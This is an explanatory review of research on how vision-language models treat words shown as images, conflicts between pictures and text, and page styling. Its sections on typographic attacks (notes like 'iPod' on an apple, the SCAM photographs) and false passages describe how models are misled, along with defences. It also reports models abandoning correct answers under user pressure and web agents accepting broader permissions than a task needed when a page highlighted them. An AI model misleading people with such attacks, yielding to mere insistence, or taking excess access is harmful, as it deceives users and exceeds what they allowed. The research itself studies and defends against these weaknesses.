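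A perfect transcript doesn't completely rule out misreading, because the model transcribes the image and solves the problem in separate requests. It might copy a "7" correctly when transcribing but overlook it when solving. Misreading also matters more at low resolution. In REST+, Claude Haiku 4.5 transcribed the text perfectly in 94.3% of images at 200 dots per inch, but only 57.4% at 50.

Sun and colleagues argue that the main cause is "reasoning collapse", in which a model given an image skips the working and answers at once. The evidence is strong for Qwen3-VL-8B. Its responses to arithmetic problems were much shorter when the problems were shown as images than as text, and both remedies that restored the working also restored the accuracy.

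InternVL3-8B doesn't fit this account. On the same arithmetic problems, it wrote an average of 142 words from images and 131 from text, yet its accuracy was only 42.5% from images, compared with 78.0% from text. On MMLU, it averaged 122 words from images and only 5 from text, often because it transcribed the question before answering, and its accuracy was 26 points lower from images. Response length is a poor measure of how much a model reasons, since the extra words may be copied from the question.

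The types of error give the theory only limited support. Sun and colleagues sorted 5,245 wrong answers and found that calculation errors made up 16.7% of the errors from images and 11.1% of those from text, as one would expect if the models were skipping steps. But when they compared errors within the same model and benchmark, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

REST also counts against the theory, because its prompts asked every model to reason step by step and the answers still changed between text and image. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite lost 29 points in arithmetic under those prompts. Models not writing out their working is probably the main reason for the very large gaps in Sun and colleagues' arithmetic tests, but many of the differences in REST must have another cause.

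### Separate internal representations

One possible explanation is that the model internally represents words typed as text differently from words printed in an image. Van Sprang and colleagues tested this by giving open models 1,000 everyday objects in three forms: a photograph, an image of the object's written name, and the name as text. For each input, they averaged the vectors (lists of numbers) that the model had computed for its tokens into a single vector.

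They then checked whether each image's vector pointed in nearly the same direction as the vector for the matching text. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. An image of the written word "shark" counted as a match if its vector was closer to the vector for the typed word "shark" than to those for the other 999 names.

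Models with more matches also tended to have higher RER. This fits the idea that a model answers consistently when the two forms produce similar internal representations. However, the comparison covers only a few models, and better training might improve both the matches and the consistency without one causing the other. Van Sprang and colleagues suggest testing this by training a model to bring the two representations closer and checking whether its answers become more consistent.

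In one experiment, Sun and colleagues trained only the vision encoder, and Qwen3-VL-8B's arithmetic score on images rose to 85.3%. How the model represents an image can therefore affect whether it solves the problem, even when the language model stays the same. But the training target was still a full written solution, so the encoder may have learned to produce a signal that triggers step-by-step working. If so, the separate representations of text and images and the missing step-by-step working could be two descriptions of the same failure.

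### Fonts and real documents

Models might also do worse with rendered questions because plain text on a blank white canvas looks unlike the documents in their training data. Sun and colleagues tested this by comparing their standard font with a monospaced font, a handwriting font and white-on-black type. Accuracy changed by as much as 38 points and fell most with the handwriting font. Two of the models could still copy the handwriting with a character error rate of 0.5% to 1.7%, so illegibility probably wasn't the main reason for the drop.

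Van Sprang and colleagues, by contrast, found that fonts made almost no difference. Most of the models they tested stayed within 2 points across a standard, a monospaced and a cursive font. Sun and colleagues suggest that the studies disagree because REST measures consistency, while their own study measured accuracy. That can't be the reason, because van Sprang and colleagues also compared accuracy across fonts.

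A better explanation may lie in how the two studies differed. They used different fonts, and REST+ contains only MMLU questions, while Sun and colleagues also tested arithmetic and programming. The prompts may matter most. If a model isn't asked to show its working, a slight change in appearance could make it guess the answer instead of solving the problem, and accuracy would vary widely. The same change might have no effect when the prompt asks the model to work step by step. Testing each font with both kinds of prompt would show whether this is the reason.

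A third benchmark, *VISTA-Bench* (2026), reports only minor differences between standard fonts, as REST did. It also reports that Qwen3-VL-8B's MMLU score fell from 76.0% to 68.5% when the questions became images, almost the same loss as the 7.4 points that Sun and colleagues measured.

On real documents, models sometimes did better with images than with text. Sun and colleagues tested models on QASPER, a set of questions about scientific papers, giving them either a paper's text or images of its PDF pages. GPT-5.2 scored 51.9% with text and 77.3% with images, and the other models they compared also did better with images. The researchers had removed questions that depended on tables or figures, so these shouldn't explain the difference. They suggest that the models were familiar with PDF pages because they had seen many during training.

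Their fuller results suggest another explanation. They also rendered the plain text of the same papers as images, without the original layout, and GPT-5.2 scored 70.9%. Three-quarters of the improvement therefore remained without the familiar look of a PDF. The text score may be low partly because of how the models phrased their answers to the long text, or how GPT-5 graded them. When Sun and colleagues instead measured how many words each answer shared with the reference answer, text scored 25.6 out of 100 and the PDF images 29.6, a much smaller difference.

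A smaller test with 100 questions about Wikipedia articles gave the opposite result. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 95.0% when given a passage as text and 95.5% when given it as a plain image, but only 84.5% with a screenshot of the real Wikipedia page. If familiarity mattered most, the model should have scored highest with the screenshot. But the wording on the live page sometimes differed from the passage, so the model didn't always see the same content.

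The reversal on QASPER shows that images aren't always worse than text, but it isn't enough reason for a user to turn a text file into a PDF before asking about it.

### Pictures in place of words

Many of the largest reported gaps come from a different kind of test. *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) replaced words in 1,516 MMLU questions with pictures of the things they name, such as playing cards or a gas tank. All 42 models scored lower with the pictures, by between 4.2 and 47.4 points and by 19.6 on average.

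However, a picture of a gas tank doesn't have the same content as the words "gas tank". The model has to recognise the object and work out which term the question intends. Two people choosing from four terms picked the right one for about 90% of the pictures, so some of the substitutions were unclear even to humans.

Hua and colleagues ran two controls on nine of the models, and these tell us more about printed text than the main result does. The first kept the original words and added blank white images the same size as the pictures. Accuracy changed by at most one percentage point, so the extra visual tokens did no harm by themselves. The second replaced each term with an image of the printed term. If images as such were the problem, this should have lowered accuracy about as much as the pictures did.

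| Model | All text | Some words as images of print | Same words as pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.4% | 97.6% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0% | 97.6% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.5% | 91.7% | 88.4% |
| InternVL3-78B | 94.3% | 87.3% | 68.5% |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 71.0% | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| InternVL3-1B | 50.2% | 29.7% | 28.4% |

The three commercial models lost less than one point when they had to read printed terms, and several more when they had to interpret pictures. The two weakest models' scores fell sharply as soon as any words became images. A gap measured with *TokenSwap* is therefore a poor guide to how a strong model will handle a scanned letter. The printed-term control is also limited, because most of each question was still text and the printed terms were only words or short phrases, which are easier to read than a full page.

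Models trained to reason at length scored 10.1 points lower on average with the pictures, compared with 25.5 points lower for the others. Reasoning may explain part of this difference, but many of the reasoning models were also newer and more capable in general. Asking ordinary models to think step by step raised their scores on both versions but didn't reliably narrow the gap between them. This differs from the result with the arithmetic images, and it makes sense if the models have trouble recognising objects, which extra working can't fix.

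### Newer models

The strongest models in these studies answer questions about as accurately from images as from text. In Sun and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 scored at most 1.4 points lower with images than with text on MMLU, ARC and a set of graduate-level science questions, and slightly higher on arithmetic. The newer models in Shi's tests were GPT-6.1 and Gemini 4, and only GPT-6.1 did worse with images. REST has not been updated with models of that generation, but the smaller commercial models it tested show that accuracy can stay level even when individual answers change between text and image.

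Form can also affect whether a model accepts what a passage says. Lee, Yoon and Kim (September 2026) tested this with 13 models in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*. They asked each model a factual question five times without any source, and kept the question only if the model gave the same answer every time. They then gave the model a passage that supported a different answer, either as text or as an image of that text, and asked the question three more times. They counted the model as following the passage only if all three answers agreed with the passage.

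To compare the two forms, they used a normalised gap:

gap = 100 × (following rate with image − following rate with text) ÷ (following rate with image + following rate with text)

On one of the two sets of questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the passage 2.5 times as often when it came as an image, a gap of +42.9. On the other set, it followed the image about 1.6 times as often, a gap of +22.6. GPT-5.4 had smaller gaps in the same direction, +15.3 and +3.8. GPT-4o followed images more often on one set and text more often on the other. Two older open models from the LLaVA family consistently followed text more.

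The normalised gap makes it hard to judge how much this matters in practice, because a model that follows 5% of the images and 2% of the texts gets the same +42.9 as one that follows 100% and 40%. The gap also doesn't measure whether the model was right. A model that accepts a false passage more readily as an image is easier to mislead with a screenshot, but accepting a correct passage is an improvement when the model's memory is out of date.

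## When written words and the picture disagree

Suppose someone photographs a clock beside a note that reads "taxi" and asks a model what the photograph shows. The clock and the note are cues, or pieces of evidence about the answer. Cues conflict when they support different answers, and the model's answer shows which cue had more influence.

The words can be part of the image, like the note, or reach the model as ordinary text alongside it, like a caption or a user's message. Researchers often call both cases conflicts between text and image, but only words inside the image can be too small or blurred to read.

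Some studies of the second kind also use scanned documents as images. If a scan shows the invoice number 100001 and the passage has 52479, the model has to choose between printed text and typed text, so the result is weak evidence of how it treats pictures.

Relying on the words is sometimes right. If a jar of white crystals is labeled "salt", the label is better evidence of what's inside than the look of the crystals. Most of the experiments below avoid this problem by using questions that can be answered from the picture, and they count that answer as correct.

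### Typographic attacks, from CLIP to SCAM

A typographic attack places misleading words in an image so that a model misjudges what the image shows. The term comes from OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a March 2021 post about a model called CLIP. CLIP labels an image by scoring how well it matches each of several captions and choosing the best match. One of OpenAI's pictures, reproduced in The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, shows an apple with a handwritten note that reads "iPod". CLIP labelled the apple an iPod. It also labelled a poodle a piggy bank when the picture had dollar signs on it.

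OpenAI traced these errors to parts of the network that respond to a concept in any form. One of them responded to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man, so a written word could partly have the same effect as a picture of the thing it names.

The choice of captions matters too. If the only options are "cat" and "dog", a picture of a cat with the word "dog" on it partly matches both. When Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, added a caption for a cat with the word "dog" written on it, CLIP could usually tell the animal from the word. In their tests, typographic attacks also worked on models that write answers, including GPT-4V and Google's Bard. On the open models they tested, performance fell further when the lettering was more visible. The average drop was 42.07%, and prompts that drew more attention to the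 picture's contents reduced it to 13.90%.

These attacks used wrong labels picked at random. In *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks*, Qraitem, Tasnim and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4V write more convincing ones, each with a supporting sentence. For a photograph of an old Volkswagen, it wrote the label "Audi" and a sentence about "re-imagining an old design for a modern era". GPT-4V identified 72.7% of the pictures correctly without added text, 66.0% with random wrong labels and only 31.8% with its own labels and sentences. MiniGPT-4 lost only 5 points, probably because it was bad at reading. Telling the models to ignore the text helped GPT-4V most, but it made MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP worse.

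In April 2025, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues published *SCAM*, the largest set of real photographs of such attacks. Each of its 1,162 photographs shows an everyday object next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. For comparison, the researchers made a second version of each photograph with the writing covered. They then asked each model whether the photograph showed the object or the thing named on the note.

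| Model | Writing covered | Writing visible | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 8.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 14.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.4% | 84.7% | 14.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% | 15.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 98.9% | 58.0% | 40.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% | 47.1 |
| CLIP (the version inside LLaVA) | 99.2% | 33.9% | 65.4 |

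The 99 CLIP-type models lost 26 points on average, and larger notes misled them more. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that models like LLaVA inherit this weakness from their vision encoders and that a larger language model can compensate for it. The LLaVA results support the second suggestion. Both LLaVA models in the table use the same CLIP encoder, which on its own chose the word on the note two times out of three, yet the larger model was right 85% of the time. The encoder must therefore still pass on enough information to recognise the object.

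The first part is less certain. Gemma 3 12B was among the worst models, even though its encoder is from the SigLIP family, which resisted the notes better than CLIP in the researchers' comparison. They also gave LLaVA a more resistant encoder in a preliminary experiment and saw no clear improvement.

Larger models are now misled by a random word on a note far less than CLIP was in 2021, and some defences work without access to a model's internals. In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) first tested why added words mislead models. Two open models answered 57% of questions correctly when the pictures contained misleading words. Changing how the words looked, such as by blurring, rotating or shrinking them, raised this to 65%. Changing or removing their meaning raised it to 87%, close to the 89% the models scored on clean pictures.

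Their defence, published in August 2026, uses this result. The defence finds the words that could affect the answer and makes two copies of the picture, replacing the words in each with different irrelevant ones. If the model gives the same answer for both copies, that answer replaces the original. If the answers differ, the original stands, which protects questions that depend on reading a sign. The method corrected 68% to 75% of the errors caused by the attacks, and it made wrong about 1% or less of the answers that were still right. But it could fail on the jar of salt, because without the label the model might answer "sugar" both times, and the defence would then replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

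Lu and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The strongest models in the SCAM results date from 2024 and 2025. Neither set of results covers the frontier models of late 2026.

### "Blind faith in text"

Deng, Cao and colleagues argued in *Words or Vision* (March 2025) that VLMs have "blind faith in text". The text was a passage supplied alongside the image. The researchers asked ten models 5,500 questions about photographs, documents, mathematical figures and web pages, pairing each question in turn with a passage that supported the right answer, one that supported a wrong answer, and one that was irrelevant. GPT-4o wrote the true and false passages for most of the questions. The prompt warned the models that the text might contain errors.

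The researchers also asked each question with only the picture and with only the passage. They looked at the cases where these two answers differed and calculated a text preference ratio:

text preference ratio = answers that match the passage ÷ (answers that match the passage + answers that match the picture)

The table shows results for photographs with false passages.

| Model | Accuracy without a passage | Accuracy with a false passage | Text preference ratio |
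|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | 29.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.8% | 51.6% | 52.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0% | 42.9% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku | 50.1% | 25.5% | 82.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 85.5% |

The ratio excludes answers that match neither the passage nor the picture, so it can make a model look safer than it is. Qwen2-VL-7B had almost the same ratio as GPT-4o but lost 35 points of accuracy, compared with 8 for GPT-4o. Some of that loss must come from answers that matched neither.

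"Blind faith" fairly describes LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which chose the passage's answer about as often when the passage was true (86.3%) as when it was false (85.5%). But not just any text misled it, since its accuracy stayed at 79.4% with passages from unrelated Wikipedia articles. The phrase doesn't fit Claude Sonnet at all on these photographs, although its ratio rose to 29.1% on mathematical figures.

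The web-page test is the closest to ordinary use. The models received a screenshot of a page together with its HTML and had to name the brand. In the false condition, the HTML named a different brand, as phishing sites can do to avoid detection. Molmo-7B-D's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 41.4%, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet lost no accuracy. With some models, a product that sends both the pixels and the underlying text could therefore be less reliable than one that sends only the pixels.

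Deng and colleagues tried to reduce the preference for text. Telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text lowered its average ratio only from 16.8% to 14.2%. Phi-3.5 relied more on the passage when it came before the image. Training worked much better than this instruction. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, which included true, false and irrelevant passages, LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy with false passages rose from 28.7% to 71.3%. Its accuracy with true passages fell from 92.3% to 87.6%, so it also made less use of helpful text.

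The researchers suggest that the preference comes from training, because VLMs learn from far more pure text than text with images. They support this with a theorem in which the upper limit on a model's error with images rises as the share of pure text in the training data grows. But a higher upper limit doesn't mean the error itself is higher, and the theorem doesn't cover conflicts between a passage and a picture, so it mainly shows that the explanation is possible.

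### Persuasive messages

The text that conflicts with a picture can also be a user's argument. In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (EACL 2026), Zhang, Ding and colleagues tested whether a user could talk a model out of a correct answer. They started with 2,000 multiple-choice questions about pictures and kept the 920 that all eleven models got right. After a model answered, the user contradicted it and argued for the most tempting wrong option.

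Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the messages in four styles. In one example, the picture showed a bird in flight and the user claimed it was sitting. In the repetitive message, the user only insisted on this. In the logical one, the user cited the bird's "stationary posture and the lack of motion blur". In the third, the user claimed to be an expert in image processing, and in the fourth, the user used emotional language. The table shows how often five of the models kept the right answer after one message.

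| Model | Repetition | Logic | Expertise | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.3% | 90.7% | 93.8% | 91.6% |
| GPT-4o | 26.4% | 79.6% | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.8% | 42.6% | 59.1% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.3% | 10.5% | 16.6% | 23.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.9% | 14.0% | 16.7% | 17.5% |

Across all eleven models and four styles, accuracy fell from 100% to about 52%. Three more rounds of persuasion reduced accuracy much less than the first. Zhang and colleagues conclude that logical arguments mislead open models most and that repetition misleads commercial models most. The second claim holds for only two of their four commercial models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, resisted repetition far better than logic.

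GPT-4o changed its answer much more often after the repetitive messages, which contained no evidence, than after the arguments. This suggests that the study measures more than trust in text, since the model may have been giving in to an insistent user without treating the claim as good evidence. That explanation fits Deng and colleagues' passages less well, because they were presented as background information, with a warning. To separate the two effects, researchers could present the same false sentence once as the user's opinion and once as a caption.

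Zhang and colleagues also turned off the models' extended reasoning and required answers in a strict format, so the models had little chance to check the claims against the picture. Instructing the commercial models in the system prompt to examine the image carefully raised their accuracy by 4 to 9 points.

The models had answered every question correctly before the persuasion began, so they had evidently extracted the relevant information from the pictures. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about pictures that contradict a model's language prior, as a photograph of a blue banana would. It reports that the visual fact was present in the models' internal states even when the answer followed the prior. A larger model of the same family followed the picture more often. On questions about colour, InternVL2-8B did so 58% of the time and the 26B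 version 87%.

### A rule for combining the evidence

A model might choose the passage's answer because it gives text more weight or because the passage is clearer than the picture. The text preference ratio can't distinguish these explanations. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, October 2026) tries to separate them with a method from research on human perception. People watching a ventriloquist hear the voice come from the puppet, but they rely less on sight when their view is poor.

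The researchers collected 2,765 questions about documents, photographs and street scenes, each with a picture that supported one answer and a passage that supported another. They blurred each picture to six degrees and replaced words in each passage at six levels, from none to all, which gave 36 versions of each question. They tested four open models: Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma3-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash. The models moved towards the picture's answer as more words in the passage were replaced, and towards the passage's answer as the picture became more blurred.

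To measure these shifts, Barua and colleagues used the log-odds of the passage's answer over the picture's. A positive score favours the passage and a negative one favours the picture. (They averaged over the tokens of each answer so that longer answers weren't at a disadvantage, which makes the scores only approximately log-odds.) They took the score in four situations:

- with only the question, which gives π_0, the model's preference before it has any evidence;
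- with the question and the passage, which gives s_T;
- with the question and the picture, which gives s_V;
- with all three, which gives s_J, the joint score that the rule has to predict.

Bayes' rule states how evidence should change the odds between two answers. In log-odds, the strength of the evidence is added to the earlier preference, as it was for the misprint "prbolem". The strength of the passage's evidence is therefore the change the passage causes on its own, e_T = s_T − π_0, and the picture's is e_V = s_V − π_0. Usually e_V is negative, because the picture supports the other answer.

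If the passage and the picture are independent pieces of evidence, their strengths simply add up. Barua and colleagues also allowed each model to give one source more weight than the other:

s_J = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π_0

Here β_T is the weight of the passage's evidence and β_V is the weight of the picture's. A weight of 1 means the evidence has the same effect when combined with the other source as it has alone. The researchers estimated one pair of weights for each model on each set of questions, and used that pair for every question in the set.

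### How well the rule predicts

Barua and colleagues estimated the weights from versions in which they had degraded only the picture or only the passage. They then predicted the scores for new questions with both degraded. The table compares the rule with four alternatives, using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average score.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma3-4B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
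|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the source with the stronger score | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Add both, with weights of 1 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| **Add both, with fitted weights** | **0.85** | **0.80** | **0.69** | **0.86** |
| Also let one source change the effect of the other | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Also fit a weight for π_0 and a constant | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

The models evidently combined the two sources, because the rule that uses only the stronger one did much worse. The two more complicated rules hardly improved on the weighted sum. The researchers also damaged the sources in other ways, blacking out parts of the pictures and rewriting the passages to support their answers less clearly, and the old weights predicted the results almost as well as newly fitted ones.

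### More weight on the picture, but the passage wins

A model can favour pictures and still give the passage's answer. Suppose a photograph taken at dusk shows a dark blue door, the caption mentions "the black front door", and a model is asked what colour the door is. Suppose also that the model's weights are 0.5 for passages and 0.8 for pictures.

With only the question, the model slightly prefers "black", so π_0 = 0.2. With the caption alone, its score is 5.2, which makes e_T = 5.2 − 0.2 = 5.0. With the photograph alone, its score is −2.3, which makes e_V = −2.3 − 0.2 = −2.5. The caption's evidence is twice as strong because the caption names the colour, while the photograph is dim. With both, the rule gives:

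s_J = (0.5 × 5.0) + (0.8 × −2.5) + 0.2 = 2.5 − 2.0 + 0.2 = 0.7

A score of 0.7 makes "black" about twice as likely as "blue". If someone took the photograph again at noon and e_V became −4.0, the joint score with the same weights would be 2.5 − 3.2 + 0.2 = −0.5, and the model would favour "blue".

Qwen3.5-4B behaved similarly on the street scenes. It gave passages a weight of 0.48 and pictures 0.71, but with undamaged inputs the evidence averaged a strength of 4.77 for passages and only 1.65 for pictures, so the passages contributed nearly twice as much after weighting. GLM-4.6V-Flash also gave pictures more weight, whereas Qwen2.5-VL-3B favoured passages on all three sets of questions. For every model and every set, the evidence from undamaged passages was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the evidence from pictures.

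Barua and colleagues conclude that what looks like blind faith in text is largely a result of stronger evidence from the text. But they measured the strength of that evidence by how far the passage alone moved the model, so a model that accepted any passage without question would have a high score for text evidence (e_T), even if it gave text only a modest weight. The rule shows that the models don't necessarily favour text when they combine it with a picture, but they may trust the passage too much before combining the two.

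Resizing the document scans probably also made them weaker evidence. To give all images about the same number of pixels, the researchers shrank the average scan to a fifteenth of its original pixel count, which left the letters at about a quarter of their original height. In a product that keeps scans sharp, models might follow the picture more often.

### Are the two sources independent?

Adding the two strengths is correct only if the passage and the picture are independent once the answer is fixed:

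P(passage and picture | answer) = P(passage | answer) × P(picture | answer)

Real captions are often not independent of the picture. If the person who wrote "the black front door" was looking at the same dim photograph, the caption and the photograph share a source of error. The caption then adds almost no evidence that the door is black, and a model that adds the strength of the caption's evidence to the photograph's counts the same evidence twice.

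Barua and colleagues tested whether the models' answers fit the assumption by adding the term β_I e_T e_V to the rule, which lets the effect of the passage depend on the strength of the picture's evidence. This raised the average R² by at most 0.001. In a separate comparison, a random forest, a flexible method that can detect many other kinds of interaction, improved on the rule by at most 0.015. Simple addition therefore describes these models' answers well.

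That doesn't make addition the right way to weigh a caption. The researchers also made the passage and the picture support different answers in every example, so the tests can't show much about double counting, which matters most when the sources agree.

### Larger models, reasoning and words inside the picture

The rule worked about as well for three larger models from the same families, with an R² of 0.87 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 0.82 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.76 for Gemma3-12B. The larger Qwen2.5 and Gemma models gave text less weight relative to pictures than their smaller versions did. Qwen2.5-VL-3B weighted passages up to 1.45 times as heavily as pictures, while the 7B model weighted the two almost equally.

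These are still small models, and nobody has yet shown that the rule holds for a frontier model. *Believing Is Seeing* (November 2026) includes three frontier commercial models in its study of 2,320 conflicts, but the pictures in that study contradict the model's language prior, not a written passage. Barua and colleagues' method may be difficult to extend to commercial models because it requires the probabilities of particular answers, which many services don't provide.

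The evidence on reasoning is indirect. Barua and colleagues let the four original models reason for up to 512 tokens before choosing between the two answers. They asked each question twice, with the answer letters swapped the second time, and dropped the 20% to 25% of cases in which the model changed its answer. In the remaining cases, the model's choice agreed with the sign of s_J 75% to 82% of the time. Agreement was 82% to 94% in the third of cases with the strongest scores and 63% to 69% in the third with the weakest.

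Reasoning therefore changed many of the close decisions. The comparison used the measured s_J, not the value the rule predicts, so the rule would probably do somewhat worse. It is still unknown whether reasoning changes the weights or lets a model extract stronger evidence from the picture.

The SCAM photographs would make it possible to test the rule on words inside a picture, which Barua and colleagues didn't study. A photograph of the note alone would measure the strength of the written word, the version with the writing covered would measure the strength of the object, and the original would give the joint score. If the rule held there too, it could show whether small models fail on sticky notes because they give writing too much weight or because they get too little evidence from the object.

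## Layout, colour, size and photographs

In the previous section, the words and the picture supported different answers. Most of a page's design doesn't support any answer. An orange background behind a news story is no evidence that the story is accurate, but it may still change what a model does with the story.

Most experiments on page design measure what a model chooses, so they are weak evidence about what it trusts. Suppose a model browses a news site for a user, and one story has an orange background. The background could affect whether the model notices the story (attention), whether it opens that story instead of another (choice), and whether it takes the story to be true and tells the user that the events happened (belief). Evidence of one effect doesn't establish another. A model can notice a story and skip it, and a fact-checking tool might open a story because its headline looks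 doubtful.

### What web agents click

A web agent is a model that operates a browser by scrolling and clicking. In January 2026, Yu, Yu and colleagues introduced a test called VAF (Visual Attribute Factors) in *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* They saved pages from Amazon, eBay, Booking, Expedia and NPR, took the first item on each page, and changed its styling in 48 ways without changing its words. The agents had to find the "best" laptop, hotel, news article and so on, in 50 trials for each version. Three of the four agents were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the fourth was OpenAI's commercial Computer Use Agent. None is a frontier model of late 2026.

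Bright backgrounds raised clicks on the item by 11.7 percentage points on average. Enlarging the item from 0.8 to 1.2 times its normal size raised clicks by 12 points, and enlarging it to 1.5 times raised them by 20. Position had an even larger effect on some agents. When the researchers moved the item from the top of the list to the end, the OpenAI agent's clicks on it fell from 36.4% to 0.8%. Typeface and text colour had no consistent effect.

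The averages hide large differences between agents and colours. A green background raised GLM-4.1V-9B's click rate from 28% to 77%, but a purple one lowered it to 6%. UI-TARS-7B clicked the item more often when it was shrunk (33%) than at its original size (26%).

The division into strong and weak factors is also less clear than the paper suggests. In its tests, several typefaces and text colours had statistically significant effects (p < 0.05), but neither enlarged size did. Some of these results may be due to chance, because about two in 48 tests would reach significance even if styling had no effect.

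When an agent is asked to pick the "best" article, there is no right answer, so almost any cue can change its choice. On the NPR page, the item was a story about a judge's ruling on deportations. If an agent clicked it more often on a bright background, the background affected which story the agent opened, but Yu and colleagues didn't ask whether the agents thought the story was true.

### Mentioning an item without clicking it

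To find out why clicks changed, Yu and colleagues also had another model check whether each agent's written reasoning mentioned the item. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the five sites.

| Agent | Change to the item | Clicked | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1V-9B | None | 28% | 41% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | Green background | 77% | 40% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | Moved to the page header | 14% | 92% |
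| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 32% | 55% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Photograph slightly blurred | 6% | 57% |
| OpenAI's agent | None | 36% | 65% |
| OpenAI's agent | Moved to the end of the list | 1% | 15% |

For OpenAI's agent, clicks and mentions fell together. The agents could stop scrolling as soon as they found a good option, so this one may often have stopped before it reached the item. If so, it didn't see the item, and the drop doesn't show that it preferred the others.

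The other two agents still mentioned the item but clicked it less often. When the item was in the page header, GLM-4.1V mentioned it in nearly every trial but clicked it half as often as before. A slightly blurred photograph left Qwen3-VL's mentions of the item unchanged but cut its clicks by four-fifths. In these cases the agents evidently detected the item but chose something else.

However, mentions are an imperfect measure of attention. With the green background, GLM-4.1V clicked the item in 77% of trials, but the checking model detected a mention of it in only 40%, so at least 37% of trials had a click without a detected mention. Either the checking model missed some mentions or the written reasoning left out part of what led to the click. The prompt also required the agents to list the items on each screen, so a mention may show only that the agent followed this instruction.

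### Tasks with a right answer

Styling matters much less when the task determines what to click. *Affora* (Gao, 2026) gave agents specific tasks with five common interface components, such as menus, in 16 visual themes. The agents completed 99.5% of the tasks when they worked from the page's code, the same as with a browser's standard controls. When they worked from screenshots, they completed 92%, compared with 94% for the standard controls. Making visual cues stronger or weaker also had almost no effect, but the agents in that test received screenshots with the clickable targets already marked, which made the task easier.

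Some tasks fall between these cases because an agent can complete them in more than one way, but one way is better. In November, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied permission requests in their paper *Visual Authority Drift*. For example, an agent that needs one photograph might have to choose between allowing access to that photograph and allowing access to the whole library. Either choice completes the task, but the second gives more access than necessary. The researchers changed only how the page presented the options, and kept the options and their effects the same.

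With a neutral design, GPT-6 Luna chose the narrowest sufficient permission 88% of the time. This fell to 64% when the page highlighted the broader option, 46% when the page preselected it, and 40% when the page did both. The model completed every task in all four conditions, so a developer who measured only task success would not have noticed a problem.

GPT-6 Luna chose the right permission 98% to 100% of the time with the same three designs when Wang and colleagues told it to work out what the task required and check its choice. The highlighted button therefore influenced the model mainly when the prompt didn't tell it to compare the options with the task.

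This is one of the few results on page design for a model from late 2026, but the set of tasks was small. Each condition had 50 tasks, made up of five scenarios in ten layouts each, so the drop from 88% to 64% is a difference of 12 tasks and could come from just two scenarios. Highlighting the broader options had no effect on GPT-6 Luna in scenarios that required two permissions.

### Photographs edited to be more appealing

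Photographs can influence models' choices too. *Visual Persuasion* (Cherep, M R and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models to choose between pairs of products, houses, hotels and job candidates from their pictures. The models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were among the strongest available when the paper appeared in February.

The researchers started with 100 pictures for each task and had an image-editing model make each one more appealing without changing the product, building or person shown. They refined the edits over 10 to 30 rounds, using Gemini 3 Flash to judge which versions were better. Each final comparison was between two different items, such as one hotel's original photograph and another hotel's edited one.

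A single round of editing raised an item's chance of being chosen by about 20 to 40 percentage points over the original. Two of the three refinement methods often added another 10 to 30 points. The researchers showed the models each pair in both orders and excluded cases where a model's choice changed with the order. The model probably had little preference in those cases, so excluding them would make the effect look larger.

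The edits often changed more than lighting or framing. The researchers found that the hotel edits added plants and more luxurious furniture, the house edits improved the landscaping, and the job candidate edits put people in business clothes. Some product edits showed what was inside. Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between presentation and substance is unclear here and that some changes could rationally make an item more attractive.

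It is sensible for a traveller to prefer the room with better furniture if the furniture exists. If it doesn't, the model's mistake is to believe that the photograph is accurate. The experiment can't show whether a choice reflects this false belief or a simple preference for attractive pictures. Asking the models to describe what a guest would find in the room would help to distinguish the two explanations.

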